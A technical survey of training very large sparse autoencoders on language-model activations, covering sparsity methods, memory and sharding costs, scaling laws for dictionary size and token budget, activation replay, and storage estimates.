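# Training large sparse autoencoders on billions of language-model activations: storage, sharding, kernels and recipe choices

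## Sparse autoencoders and why training large ones strains hardware

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a two-layer neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal computations to break them into pieces a person can read. SAEs are used in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how a trained model gets from its input to its output. The method descends from dictionary learning, which Olshausen and Field introduced for images in the 1990s, and in 2023 several groups showed that it works on small language models. By the summer of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all trained SAEs with a million or more hidden units on much bigger models. At that size, much of the difficulty comes from the limits of disk, memory and network.

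### What an SAE takes apart

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one by its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model first replaces that number with a vector, and every later layer computes a new vector from earlier vectors. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one layer. Its length depends on the model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of SAEs for seven Qwen models, lists 4,096 numbers for Qwen3-8B and 5,120 for Qwen3.5-27B. Most large SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

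A single coordinate of an activation seldom means anything on its own. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, builds on two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model uses more of these directions than the space has dimensions by making them almost perpendicular. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are present at once.

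If that is right, each activation is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a very long list, and an SAE tries to recover that list. Each entry in the SAE's list is a latent, a unit of its hidden layer with an encoder vector that detects a direction and a decoder vector that writes it back. (Some papers call latents "features".) One latent in Anthropic's largest SAE fires on the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE trained only on text. The underlying theory is less settled than persuasive examples like this suggest. Templeton and colleagues find superposition useful in practice but concede that it has had little testing.

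### The equations, and three routes to sparsity

Write $x$ for an activation of width $d$ and $n$ for the dictionary size, meaning the number of latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI study, use an encoder and decoder of this form:

$$\pi = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(\pi), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

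The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $n$ rows of $d$ numbers, one row per latent. The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation and multiplies the result by $W_{\text{enc}}$ to get the pre-activations $\pi$, one score per latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero, which gives $z$. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value in $z$ by its latent's column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation.

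That loss alone would teach the network nothing of interest. With many more latents than dimensions, an SAE can reproduce its input perfectly while using its latents in any arbitrary way, so something has to force most of them to zero. The large runs have used three methods:

- An L1 penalty charges for the total size of the latents. Here $z = \text{ReLU}(\pi)$, which zeroes negative values, and the loss becomes $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$, where $\lambda$ sets the price.
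- TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token and zeroes the rest: $z = \text{TopK}(\pi)$. The loss is the reconstruction loss with no penalty added.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and zeroes the latent below it: $z_i = \pi_i\,H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$, where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The loss is $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_0$, where $\|z\|_0$ counts the non-zero latents.

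With an L1 penalty, an SAE can lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking all its latents and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Templeton and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each $z_i$ in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector; others fix the decoder vectors at length one. JumpReLU's penalty counts non-zero latents, and because that count changes in jumps, it gives no gradient for training the thresholds. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), the Google DeepMind paper that brought JumpReLU to SAEs, estimates the gradient from pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

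An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. TopK fixes it at $k$, whereas with ReLU and JumpReLU it results from training and is adjusted through $\lambda$. L0 stayed below 300 in Anthropic's three SAEs, each of which had a million latents or more. ReLU and JumpReLU also treat each latent separately, while TopK has to compare all of a token's latents with one another, which complicates training on a cluster.

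Some latents stop firing altogether, and they are usually called dead once they have not fired over a long stretch of data, typically 10 million tokens. Dead latents take up as much memory as live ones, and a straightforward implementation does as much arithmetic on them. About 65% of the latents in Anthropic's largest SAE were dead at the end of training, which left roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million.

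### Why frontier models seem to need millions of latents

Gao and colleagues conjecture that a model with capabilities as broad as GPT-4's must represent a great many concepts, so a faithful description of its state needs a great many latents. Their measurements fit this conjecture, since larger models in the GPT-4 family required larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error when the number of active latents was held at 32.

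Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, and Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a latent for each one. They gave the model a prompt naming the borough, took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, had Claude describe what each responds to, and asked a person to judge whether the description identified the borough. Even the 34-million-latent SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They then compared the presence of a latent with how often the word occurs in text, using 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For all three dictionary sizes, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. They estimated that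 they were probably orders of magnitude short of a full set, and that collecting every latent in every layer would take far more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

The billion figure warrants some caution because it concerns latents *dedicated* to one concept, and an SAE can often express a rare concept by combining common ones. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary also just split concepts that a smaller one already had more finely. The San Francisco latent in Anthropic's 1-million-latent SAE corresponds to two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the largest. And as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and be useless, so better reconstruction at larger $n$ does not by itself justify the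 larger $n$. The case for millions of latents is strongest for finding rare and specific things. To steer the language and style of a model's output, the Qwen Team used dictionaries of about 32,000 to 128,000 latents.

Most of the published engineering detail on training at this scale comes from three 2024 projects. One is Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a suite of sparse autoencoders trained on the layers and sub-layers of the company's open Gemma 2 models.

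| Developer | Language model | Dictionary sizes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576; 4,194,304; 33,554,432 | May 2024 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 16 million (largest) | June 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | 16,384 to 1,048,576, across more than 400 SAEs | August 2024 |

These runs used models that their makers have long since replaced, and the published detail is uneven (Anthropic did not disclose even the size of Claude 3 Sonnet). Later open releases have mostly covered more layers and more models rather than training larger SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with at most about a million latents per SAE. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the DeepMind team had by then deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs, though it continued to release them for others to use.

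### An odd workload

A concrete case helps with the arithmetic. The example run is hypothetical, with sizes inside the range of real ones: activations of width 4,096, a dictionary of 1,048,576 latents, TopK with $k = 64$, and 8 billion tokens in batches of 32,768. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are almost all in two matrices:

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \approx 8.6 \text{ billion}$$

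The offsets add only about a million more. So an SAE for *one layer* of a model like Qwen3-8B has about as many parameters as the entire model. The Qwen Team's SAEs for Qwen3-8B have 65,536 latents and are a sixteenth of this size.

The SAE resembles a language model only in its parameter count. Qwen3-8B spreads its parameters over 36 layers, while the SAE has only an encoder and a decoder. In a deep network, an accelerator (a GPU or one of Google's TPUs) can send the results for one layer while it computes the next, so much of the communication between accelerators adds no extra time. Gao and colleagues found few opportunities to do this in an SAE. They also couldn't use pipeline parallelism, a standard technique that assigns different layers to different accelerators, because an SAE has so few layers.

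An SAE also receives about two thousand times as much input per token as a language model. The language model receives a token number, which fits in four bytes, while the SAE receives an activation of 4,096 numbers at two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes. Training the SAE also requires running the language model to produce those activations, then either feeding them straight into training or storing them on disk (about 66 terabytes for the example run). Because the SAE is so shallow, it processes each batch quickly and soon needs the next one. Lieberum and colleagues attribute their project's heavy data traffic to this combination of short training steps and vector inputs.

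Inside the SAE, the dictionary's width strains the hardware. Only 64 latents end up active on each token, but the encoder has to compute all 1,048,576 pre-activations to find them. A full batch produces 34 billion pre-activations, which take up 69 gigabytes at two bytes each, and TopK discards nearly all of them.

The parameters and optimizer state also take up memory. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter. With two-byte parameters and four-byte averages, the total is ten bytes per parameter. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses this figure to estimate that the largest model that fits on a 96-gigabyte TPU has roughly 9 billion parameters, with almost no memory left for data. The example run needs 86 gigabytes for its parameters and averages alone.

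Lower-precision number formats can shift this limit. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire fitted 1,048,576 latents on a single 80-gigabyte H100 GPU, where full precision did not fit, by storing Adam's averages in 8 bits and recomputing intermediate results on demand. The language model was Gemma-2-2b, whose activations are only 2,304 numbers wide. The run lasted 200 steps, enough to show that such an SAE trains but not that it ends up being good. At 0.78 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, training on 8 billion tokens would take one GPU almost 18 days.

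### Dividing the work among accelerators

The two basic ways to train on many accelerators at once differ in what each accelerator holds. Under data parallelism, each one holds a complete copy of the parameters and processes its own part of the batch. It uses those examples to compute gradients, which describe how the parameters should change. The accelerators must combine their gradients before updating the parameters so that all the copies stay identical. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums the gradients position by position and gives every accelerator the complete result. In the example run, the all-reduce has to combine 8.6 billion gradient values at every step. Data parallelism also doesn't help when a dictionary is too big for one accelerator, since every accelerator still holds all of it.

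Tensor sharding splits the dictionary instead. With eight accelerators, each would hold an eighth of the latents (131,072 encoder rows and the matching decoder columns), and all eight would process the same batch. Each can compute the pre-activations of its own latents without communicating with the others, then use its decoder columns to produce a partial reconstruction. An all-reduce sums the partial reconstructions to give $\hat{x}$. The accelerators exchange vectors of width 4,096, one per token, and each shard's gradients can stay on its own accelerator. Training runs often combine the two methods by using several groups of accelerators, with a full dictionary split across each group.

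An all-gather collects values from all accelerators and gives each one the full set, without summing. NVIDIA's documentation describes an all-reduce as equivalent to a reduce-scatter (each accelerator receives the finished sum for one portion of the data) followed by an all-gather. A sharded TopK SAE needs a separate all-gather to choose which latents to keep. Each accelerator can rank its own latents, but the 64 largest for a token may be anywhere in the dictionary, so the accelerators have to exchange their top candidates before any of them can determine which of its latents to keep.

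## Choosing dictionary size, training tokens and distinct activations

Training a large SAE requires choosing three numbers early: the dictionary size $n$, the token budget $T$ (how many activations the SAE sees in training, repeats included) and the number of distinct activations $U$ in that budget. $T$ and $U$ are equal only when no activation is repeated. Training compute grows with both $n$ and $T$, and memory grows mostly with $n$, while $U$ determines how much text the language model has to process and how much disk space the activations fill. If the SAE sees every activation eight times, training takes as much compute as a run of the same length without repeats, but needs only an eighth of the text and disk space.

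### Splitting a compute budget

Language-model developers choose model size and training length with the help of scaling laws. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate to the big run that they can afford only once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes the same procedure for SAEs on a four-layer transformer, and Templeton and colleagues used it on Claude 3 Sonnet a month later. If the activation width and the batch size stay constant, one training step costs an amount proportional to the number of latents, so

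$$\text{compute} \propto n \times \text{steps}$$

A given amount of compute can therefore train a large dictionary briefly or a smaller one for longer. The Anthropic team tried many combinations of dictionary size and training length, kept the other settings constant, and looked for the lowest loss at each level of compute.

That lowest loss fell roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied it by about the same factor. The best dictionary size and number of steps also grew as power laws, with dictionary size growing somewhat faster, although Templeton and colleagues warn that this may change at larger budgets. They used the fit to choose the number of steps for their 34-million-latent run. They trained their SAEs in a single pass over the data, so more steps always meant more distinct activations.

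Anthropic left the units off some of its plots, and less is publicly known about its training budget than about its method. The closest public figure is the default it gave in April 2024, which was 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096. That is 0.4 to 0.8 billion tokens, but the examples published with that default were dictionaries of 131,072 latents on small models.

This procedure minimises the training loss, here the squared error plus an L1 penalty. Templeton and colleagues found that SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, but they say some other measure might be a better guide. In some cases reported in the April notes, training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0, the average number of latents active on each token, by 30%. The two SAEs take the same compute to train, and their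 losses are too close for a scaling law based on loss to separate them. Most of the latents in the 34-million run also died, even though it was trained for the loss-minimising number of steps.

### Training until the loss stops falling

Gao and colleagues write $L(C)$ for the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute, whether or not the SAE would have kept improving with more training. On GPT-4, it also followed a power law, except for the smallest SAEs. Gao and colleagues call this target "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs. People use a language model for its predictions, so it makes sense to stop training at the point that gives the best predictions for the compute. But an SAE's reconstruction is only a means of getting good latents, and a lower loss at a larger $n$ doesn't guarantee those.

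Their alternative is $L(N)$, the loss that a dictionary of a given size reaches once further training no longer lowers it, within some small tolerance. The number of tokens needed to get there grew as about $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. The individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because the team tried only a coarse set of learning rates. Taking the GPT-4 exponent at face value, a dictionary with 16 times more latents needs

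$$16^{0.65} \approx 6.1 \text{ times more tokens, and } 16 \times 6.1 \approx 97 \text{ times more compute.}$$

With the GPT-2 exponent, the figures are 5.3 and 84.

Gao and colleagues think that this exponent has to rise eventually. A TopK SAE activates $k$ latents per token, so the average latent fires on $kT/n$ tokens and, apart from special measures for dead latents, learns only from those tokens. If $T$ grows as $n^{0.65}$, that number shrinks toward zero as $n^{-0.35}$, and each sixteenfold increase in $n$ leaves the average latent with 38% as many examples. Templeton and colleagues reach a steeper rule: if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Sixteen times more latents would then need 16 times more tokens and 256 times more compute. Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the dictionaries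 they trained to convergence were not yet large enough for this rule to apply.

The largest OpenAI SAE, with 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens but did not converge before the team ran out of compute, so they had to leave it out of the $L(N)$ series. Gao and colleagues would ideally stop training somewhere between $L(C)$ and $L(N)$, but they give no rule for choosing where.

They also fitted the loss at convergence as a joint function of dictionary size and sparsity:

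$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. Only the first term depends on $n$, and it falls as $n^{-(0.017 + 0.042\ln k)}$, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. The other term is an error floor that adding latents does not lower. For $k = 64$, the formula gives an error of 0.40 at 65,536 latents, 0.31 at 1,048,576 and 0.26 at 16.8 million, with a floor of 0.19. These values come from the fitted curve rather than measurements, and the one for 16.8 million lies beyond the converged runs. Going from one million latents to sixteen million would take about 97 times the compute and reduce the error by about a sixth.

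### The token budgets people actually used

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their narrowest SAEs (16,384 latents) on 4 billion tokens, their widest (1,048,576 latents) on 16 billion, and all those in between on 8 billion. These token counts look more like convenient round numbers than the output of a fitted scaling law. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), a study of SAEs that describe stretches of text instead of single tokens, used 1 billion tokens for dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

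| Source | Latents | Token budget | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 32,768 to 524,288 | 8 billion | 244,000 down to 15,000 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 40 billion | 2,500 |
| Anthropic, small models | 131,072 | 0.8 billion | 6,250 |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 65,536 | 1 billion | 15,000 |

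The last column varies by a factor of about a hundred, so there is no settled practice. The widest Gemma Scope SAEs have 64 times as many latents as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. OpenAI's exponents imply a 12- to 15-fold increase in tokens. Either the wide SAEs stopped well short of convergence or the narrow ones trained for much longer than necessary, and the replay experiments below suggest that the narrow ones had plenty of tokens. The example run uses 8 billion tokens for a million latents, or about 7,600 tokens per latent, which is half of what DeepMind used at that width and three times OpenAI's ratio.

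### What extra latents buy

OpenAI fitted its joint law at one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 of DeepMind's released SAEs, and finds that the benefit of a wider dictionary depends heavily on the layer. At 50 active latents, the exponent on $n$ starts high near the input, drops in the middle layers and peaks about five sixths of the way through, where it comes within about 0.03 of OpenAI's 0.181. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma, OpenAI happened to measure at a favourable depth, and a team working on a middle layer can expect less benefit from each added latent.

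The comparison is limited because most layers have SAEs of only two widths, and the narrower ones trained on half as many tokens, so some of the apparent gain from width may come from longer training. Zaher and colleagues acknowledge the difference in training tokens. To avoid it, they built 150 artificial datasets whose points lie on surfaces of known dimension and curvature, and trained SAEs of five widths on each with the same procedure. The surface's dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and its curvature mostly determined how much error was left at the largest width. The effect of curvature makes sense, since a sum of a few fixed directions fits a flat surface better than a curved one. Curvature may also explain part of OpenAI's error floor, which Gao and colleagues had suggested came from unstructured noise in the activations.

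A falling loss also doesn't show what the new latents represent. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) start from a simple case in which every concept is a single direction that is either present or absent, and the $i$-th most common concept appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. In this case, an SAE with $n$ latents does best by giving one to each of the $n$ most common concepts. The remaining loss comes from the rarer concepts, whose combined frequency is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The loss therefore falls as a power law in $n$, with each added latent representing another concept.

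But some concepts may occupy a curved shape, such as a circle for a cyclic concept. An SAE can keep lowering its loss on a circle by covering it with more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc. Suppose that the loss on such a shape falls as $m^{-\beta}$ when $m$ latents cover it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding latents to common shapes eventually reduces the loss more than using them to find rare concepts. In a simulation with one such shape and otherwise simple concepts, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million of the simple concepts.

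Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes. Reassuringly, when points on the artificial shapes also varied in their distance from the centre, as they may well do in real models, the loss stopped improving after a few latents. Still, loss alone can't show whether a dictionary has found ten million concepts or split a few common ones across many latents, so deciding to go from one million latents to sixteen million requires other evidence, such as the search for rare concepts that Templeton and colleagues carried out.

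### Replaying a smaller set of activations

The scaling laws above do not include $U$. Anthropic made a single pass over its data, while OpenAI trained some of its baseline GPT-2 small SAEs for six or eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, November 2026) made it clearer how much repetition an SAE can tolerate. It varied the number of distinct activations while keeping the amount of training constant.

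A sampling argument motivates their experiment. If activations were independent draws, a concept with frequency $p$ would be missing from a stored set of $U$ activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. Replaying the set gives the SAE more chances to learn the concepts in it but cannot add missing ones. So at some size, the set should cover nearly every concept the dictionary has room for, and fresh activations beyond that should add little.

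To find that size, they used activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, which have width 4,096, on ordinary web text. They trained SAEs with BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest pre-activations across a whole batch, so that each token has $k = 32$ active latents on average. The 96 runs covered every combination of four dictionary sizes (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k), three token budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion) and eight levels of repetition, from one pass over fresh data to 128 passes over a small set. They measured quality by explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in held-out activations that the SAE reproduces.

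Training on a very small set of distinct activations lowers EV. For an SAE with 16k latents trained on 128 million tokens, EV was 0.580 with 128 passes over 1 million activations and 0.639 when every activation was new. As the set grew, EV rose quickly and then levelled off. Koriagin and colleagues counted a set as large enough if its EV came within 0.005 of the best on the same curve. Because they tested sizes a factor of two apart, they give a range from the smallest size that passed to the next one up. The table shows these ranges in millions of distinct activations, with the best EV in brackets.

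| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8–16 (0.639) | 20–40 (0.652) | 20–40 (0.653) |
| 32k | 16–32 (0.661) | 40–80 (0.680) | 40–80 (0.681) |
| 64k | 16–32 (0.665) | 80–160 (0.700) | 80–160 (0.703) |
| 128k | 16–32 (0.673) | 80–160 (0.711) | 160–320 (0.720) |

In the right-hand column, the number of distinct activations required doubles each time the dictionary size does. For the three smaller dictionaries, it is the same at 640 million tokens as at 1.28 billion, so a longer run makes more passes over the same set. At the largest budget, storing only the smallest set that passed reduces storage by a factor of 8 for the widest dictionary and 64 for the narrowest, where it falls from about 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. This lowers EV by up to 0.005, which is less than a third of what doubling the dictionary gains at that budget.

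The table also shows that doubling the token budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion raised the best EV of the 16k dictionary by less than 0.001, but that of the 128k dictionary by almost 0.009. The 16k dictionary had almost stopped improving at about 39,000 tokens per latent, far fewer than the 244,000 used for DeepMind's narrowest SAEs, which had a different activation function and language model.

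### A formula for the value of repetition

To describe all 96 runs together, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on language models that run short of text. It converts a replayed set into the number of fresh activations that would be worth the same. Let $R = T/U - 1$ be the number of repeats after the first pass, and suppose that the value of a repeat decays as $e^{-r/R^*}$, where $r$ counts repeats and $R^*$ measures how many of them stay useful. Adding up the value of all the repeats gives an effective count of

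$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

$N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $T$ when the data is repeated only a few times, and replay is almost as good as new data. As repeats increase, $N_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $U(1 + R^*)$, and more passes add almost nothing to it.

The joint scaling law then subtracts one penalty for a limited dictionary and one for limited data from a ceiling:

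$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,n^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,n^{-0.526}$$

The fitted values reproduce the measured scores when $n$ is in thousands of latents and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is in millions of activations. For example, one 16k-latent run made 128 passes over 1 million activations. Its $R^*$ is about 24, so those passes were equivalent to about 25 million fresh activations, and the formula gives an EV of 0.580, matching the measurement. For 128k latents, $R^*$ falls to about 8, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repeated activations. A version of the law with the same $R^*$ for every width fitted clearly worse.

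The law's typical error across the grid was 0.0048. When fitted only to the smallest and largest token budgets, it predicted results at the middle one with a typical error of 0.0031. A fit to the three narrower dictionaries predicted the 128k dictionary's results well at 1.28 billion tokens but less accurately at smaller budgets, where that dictionary had not trained for long enough.

Most of the further checks used dictionaries of 32k latents. EV levelled off in the same way at layers 5 and 25 of Llama and in three sizes of Qwen3. At a budget of 640 million tokens, BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU all needed 40 million distinct activations, although the JumpReLU SAE had about 100 active latents per token instead of 32. The number needed depended somewhat on the kind of text, at 40 million for Python code and 80 million for mathematical text. The levelling-off therefore looks general, at least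 at this width, but the coefficients may differ for other models, so a small sweep would be sensible before using the formula on one.

The tolerance matters as much as the choice of text. For the 128k dictionary at 640 million tokens, accepting a loss of 0.01 reduces the required set from 80 million to 40 million, while a limit of 0.0025 raises it to 160 million. The main grid has only one run per setting, so differences of a few thousandths are hard to interpret.

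Other measures of quality did not always level off where EV did. Koriagin and colleagues evaluated 24 of the SAEs with SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. In its automated interpretability test, a language model describes what a latent responds to, and the description is then checked. Scores came close to their best at 40, 160 and 160 million distinct activations for the 16k, 32k and 64k dictionaries, whereas EV did so at 20, 40 and 80 million. The differences in score were small, however. SAEBench also measures feature absorption, in which other latents take over some of the cases that a concept's main latent should detect. Absorption got worse with more distinct activations at 32k and 64k, so this result doesn't count against replay.

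### From 128,000 latents to a million

At the largest budget, the lower end of each range is about 1,220 distinct activations per latent for all four widths. If that ratio held for the example run, its 1,048,576 latents would need about 1.3 billion distinct activations, or 2.6 billion at the upper end. The run would then make three to six passes over 10 to 21 terabytes of activations instead of one pass over 66 terabytes. This is an extrapolation to a dictionary eight times wider than any that Koriagin and colleagues trained, with a token budget six times larger and twice as many active latents.

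The fitted formula gives a lower figure. For the example run, it puts $R^*$ at about 2.7 and requires only about 0.6 billion distinct activations to stay within 0.005 of a run on fresh data. But its typical error for the widest dictionary at the largest budget was 0.0052, about as large as that tolerance, and it predicted worst for undertrained wide dictionaries, so the linear estimate is safer for planning.

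Templeton and colleagues' argument about meeting each concept a fixed number of times also gives some reason to expect linear growth. The frequency threshold they measured on Claude 3 Sonnet implies that, if nearly all of an SAE's $n$ latents are alive, the rarest concepts with their own latents appear about once in $n$ tokens. A set with 1,220 activations per latent would then contain each of these concepts about 1,220 times. Perhaps an SAE needs on the order of a thousand different examples of each of the rarest concepts it can hold. The two results come from different models and different kinds of measurement, so the connection is only plausible.

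If this is right, replay saves less as dictionaries grow, unless the token budget grows just as fast. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE would have needed 20 to 40 billion distinct activations, or between half and all of its 40-billion-token budget.

Explained variance (EV) could also hide damage to the representation of rare concepts, where a million-latent dictionary is supposed to be most useful. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about a 28% chance of being absent from a set of 1.28 billion activations, and its absence would have no visible effect on EV. The real chance is probably higher because mentions of a concept cluster together; one document may mention an obscure chemical thirty times. A team looking for rare concepts therefore has good reason to store more activations than would seem necessary from the EV curve alone.

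### Whether less data finds the same latents

Two SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well with different latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how much data an SAE needs to find the same latents as one trained on much more. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using four types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B, with dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 latents. To get the smaller amounts, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of each new set of activations from the language model.

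Ghosh and colleagues then paired each latent in the smaller-data SAE with one in the reference. They used Hungarian matching, an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. If both runs matched a latent to the same reference latent, they counted that reference latent as its counterpart. If both similarities were also above 0.7, they counted the latent as shared.

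| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent and its counterpart in the reference can respond to unrelated things, so having a counterpart means little on its own. For example, one latent in an SAE trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code. The stricter count is the better measure, and it was still rising at 50 million tokens.

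Meanwhile, the usual performance measures had mostly stopped changing. Reconstruction was close to the reference at 25 million tokens and only modestly worse at 5 million, and several other SAEBench scores varied with no clear trend. This is partly because the reconstruction score is insensitive. It compares the language model's loss when it runs on the SAE's output with its loss when the activations are all zero, and zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any SAE scores well. Gao and colleagues made this objection in 2024. Their 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2% on such a scale, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

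The matching results also need care, because the description of the training contradicts itself. Ghosh and colleagues write that each selected activation enters training once and that every budget gets the same number of optimisation steps. With a batch size of 2,048, both cannot be true. If each activation is used once, 5 million activations last about 2,440 steps, whereas the reference takes about 244,000. The 5-million-token SAE would then have stopped while the recipe was still raising the sparsity setting, which it does gradually over the first 5,000 steps, and its odd latents might reflect too little training more than too little data. If the number of steps was constant, that SAE saw each activation about a hundred times, and the study tests heavy replay.

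The two SAEs in the paper probably started from the same random weights, which would make their latents easier to match. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both SAEs, which is very unlikely by chance among thousands of latents. Paulo and Belrose found earlier that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different latents. Even training on 500 million tokens may therefore not lead to one definite dictionary that smaller runs gradually approach.

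Ghosh and colleagues also tried selecting activations for variety instead of at random, repeatedly picking the one farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma-2-2B, the selected vectors were 29% longer than average. SAEs trained on them scored higher on automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons but were worse at reconstruction. Random selection is the sensible default for a stored set because it preserves the frequencies of the activations that the SAE will process in use.

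For the example run, this makes the replay estimate more trustworthy for reconstruction than for the identity of particular latents. In the replay study, 20 to 40 million distinct activations were enough for a 16k dictionary's EV to level off. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B shared fewer than 30% of its latents with its reference at 50 million. To see how replay affects individual latents, a team could train one SAE on fresh activations and another on replayed ones, with the same starting weights and number of steps, and then match their latents. This would require two ordinary training runs, a modest amount of compute for a team that plans to base its conclusions on individual latents.

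## Storing activations or generating them during training

A team can get activations for training an SAE in two ways. It can run the language model over all the text once, save the activations to disk and read them back whenever it trains an SAE. Or it can run the language model during training and discard each batch of activations after using it. Saving activations requires disk space and fast reads, while generating them during training takes accelerator time and means running the language model again for any SAE trained later on the same layer.

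### What each choice costs

The disk space follows from a simple product:

$$\text{size} = \text{tokens} \times \text{width} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

In the example run, 8 billion activations of width 4,096 take up about 66 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per number and 131 TB at 32 bits. In DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper, Lieberum and colleagues report about 100 tebibytes (TiB, each about 1.1 TB) for 8 billion tokens at one site (one location in one layer) of Gemma 2 9B. That model's activations are 3,584 numbers wide, so the same formula gives 104 TiB at 32 bits.

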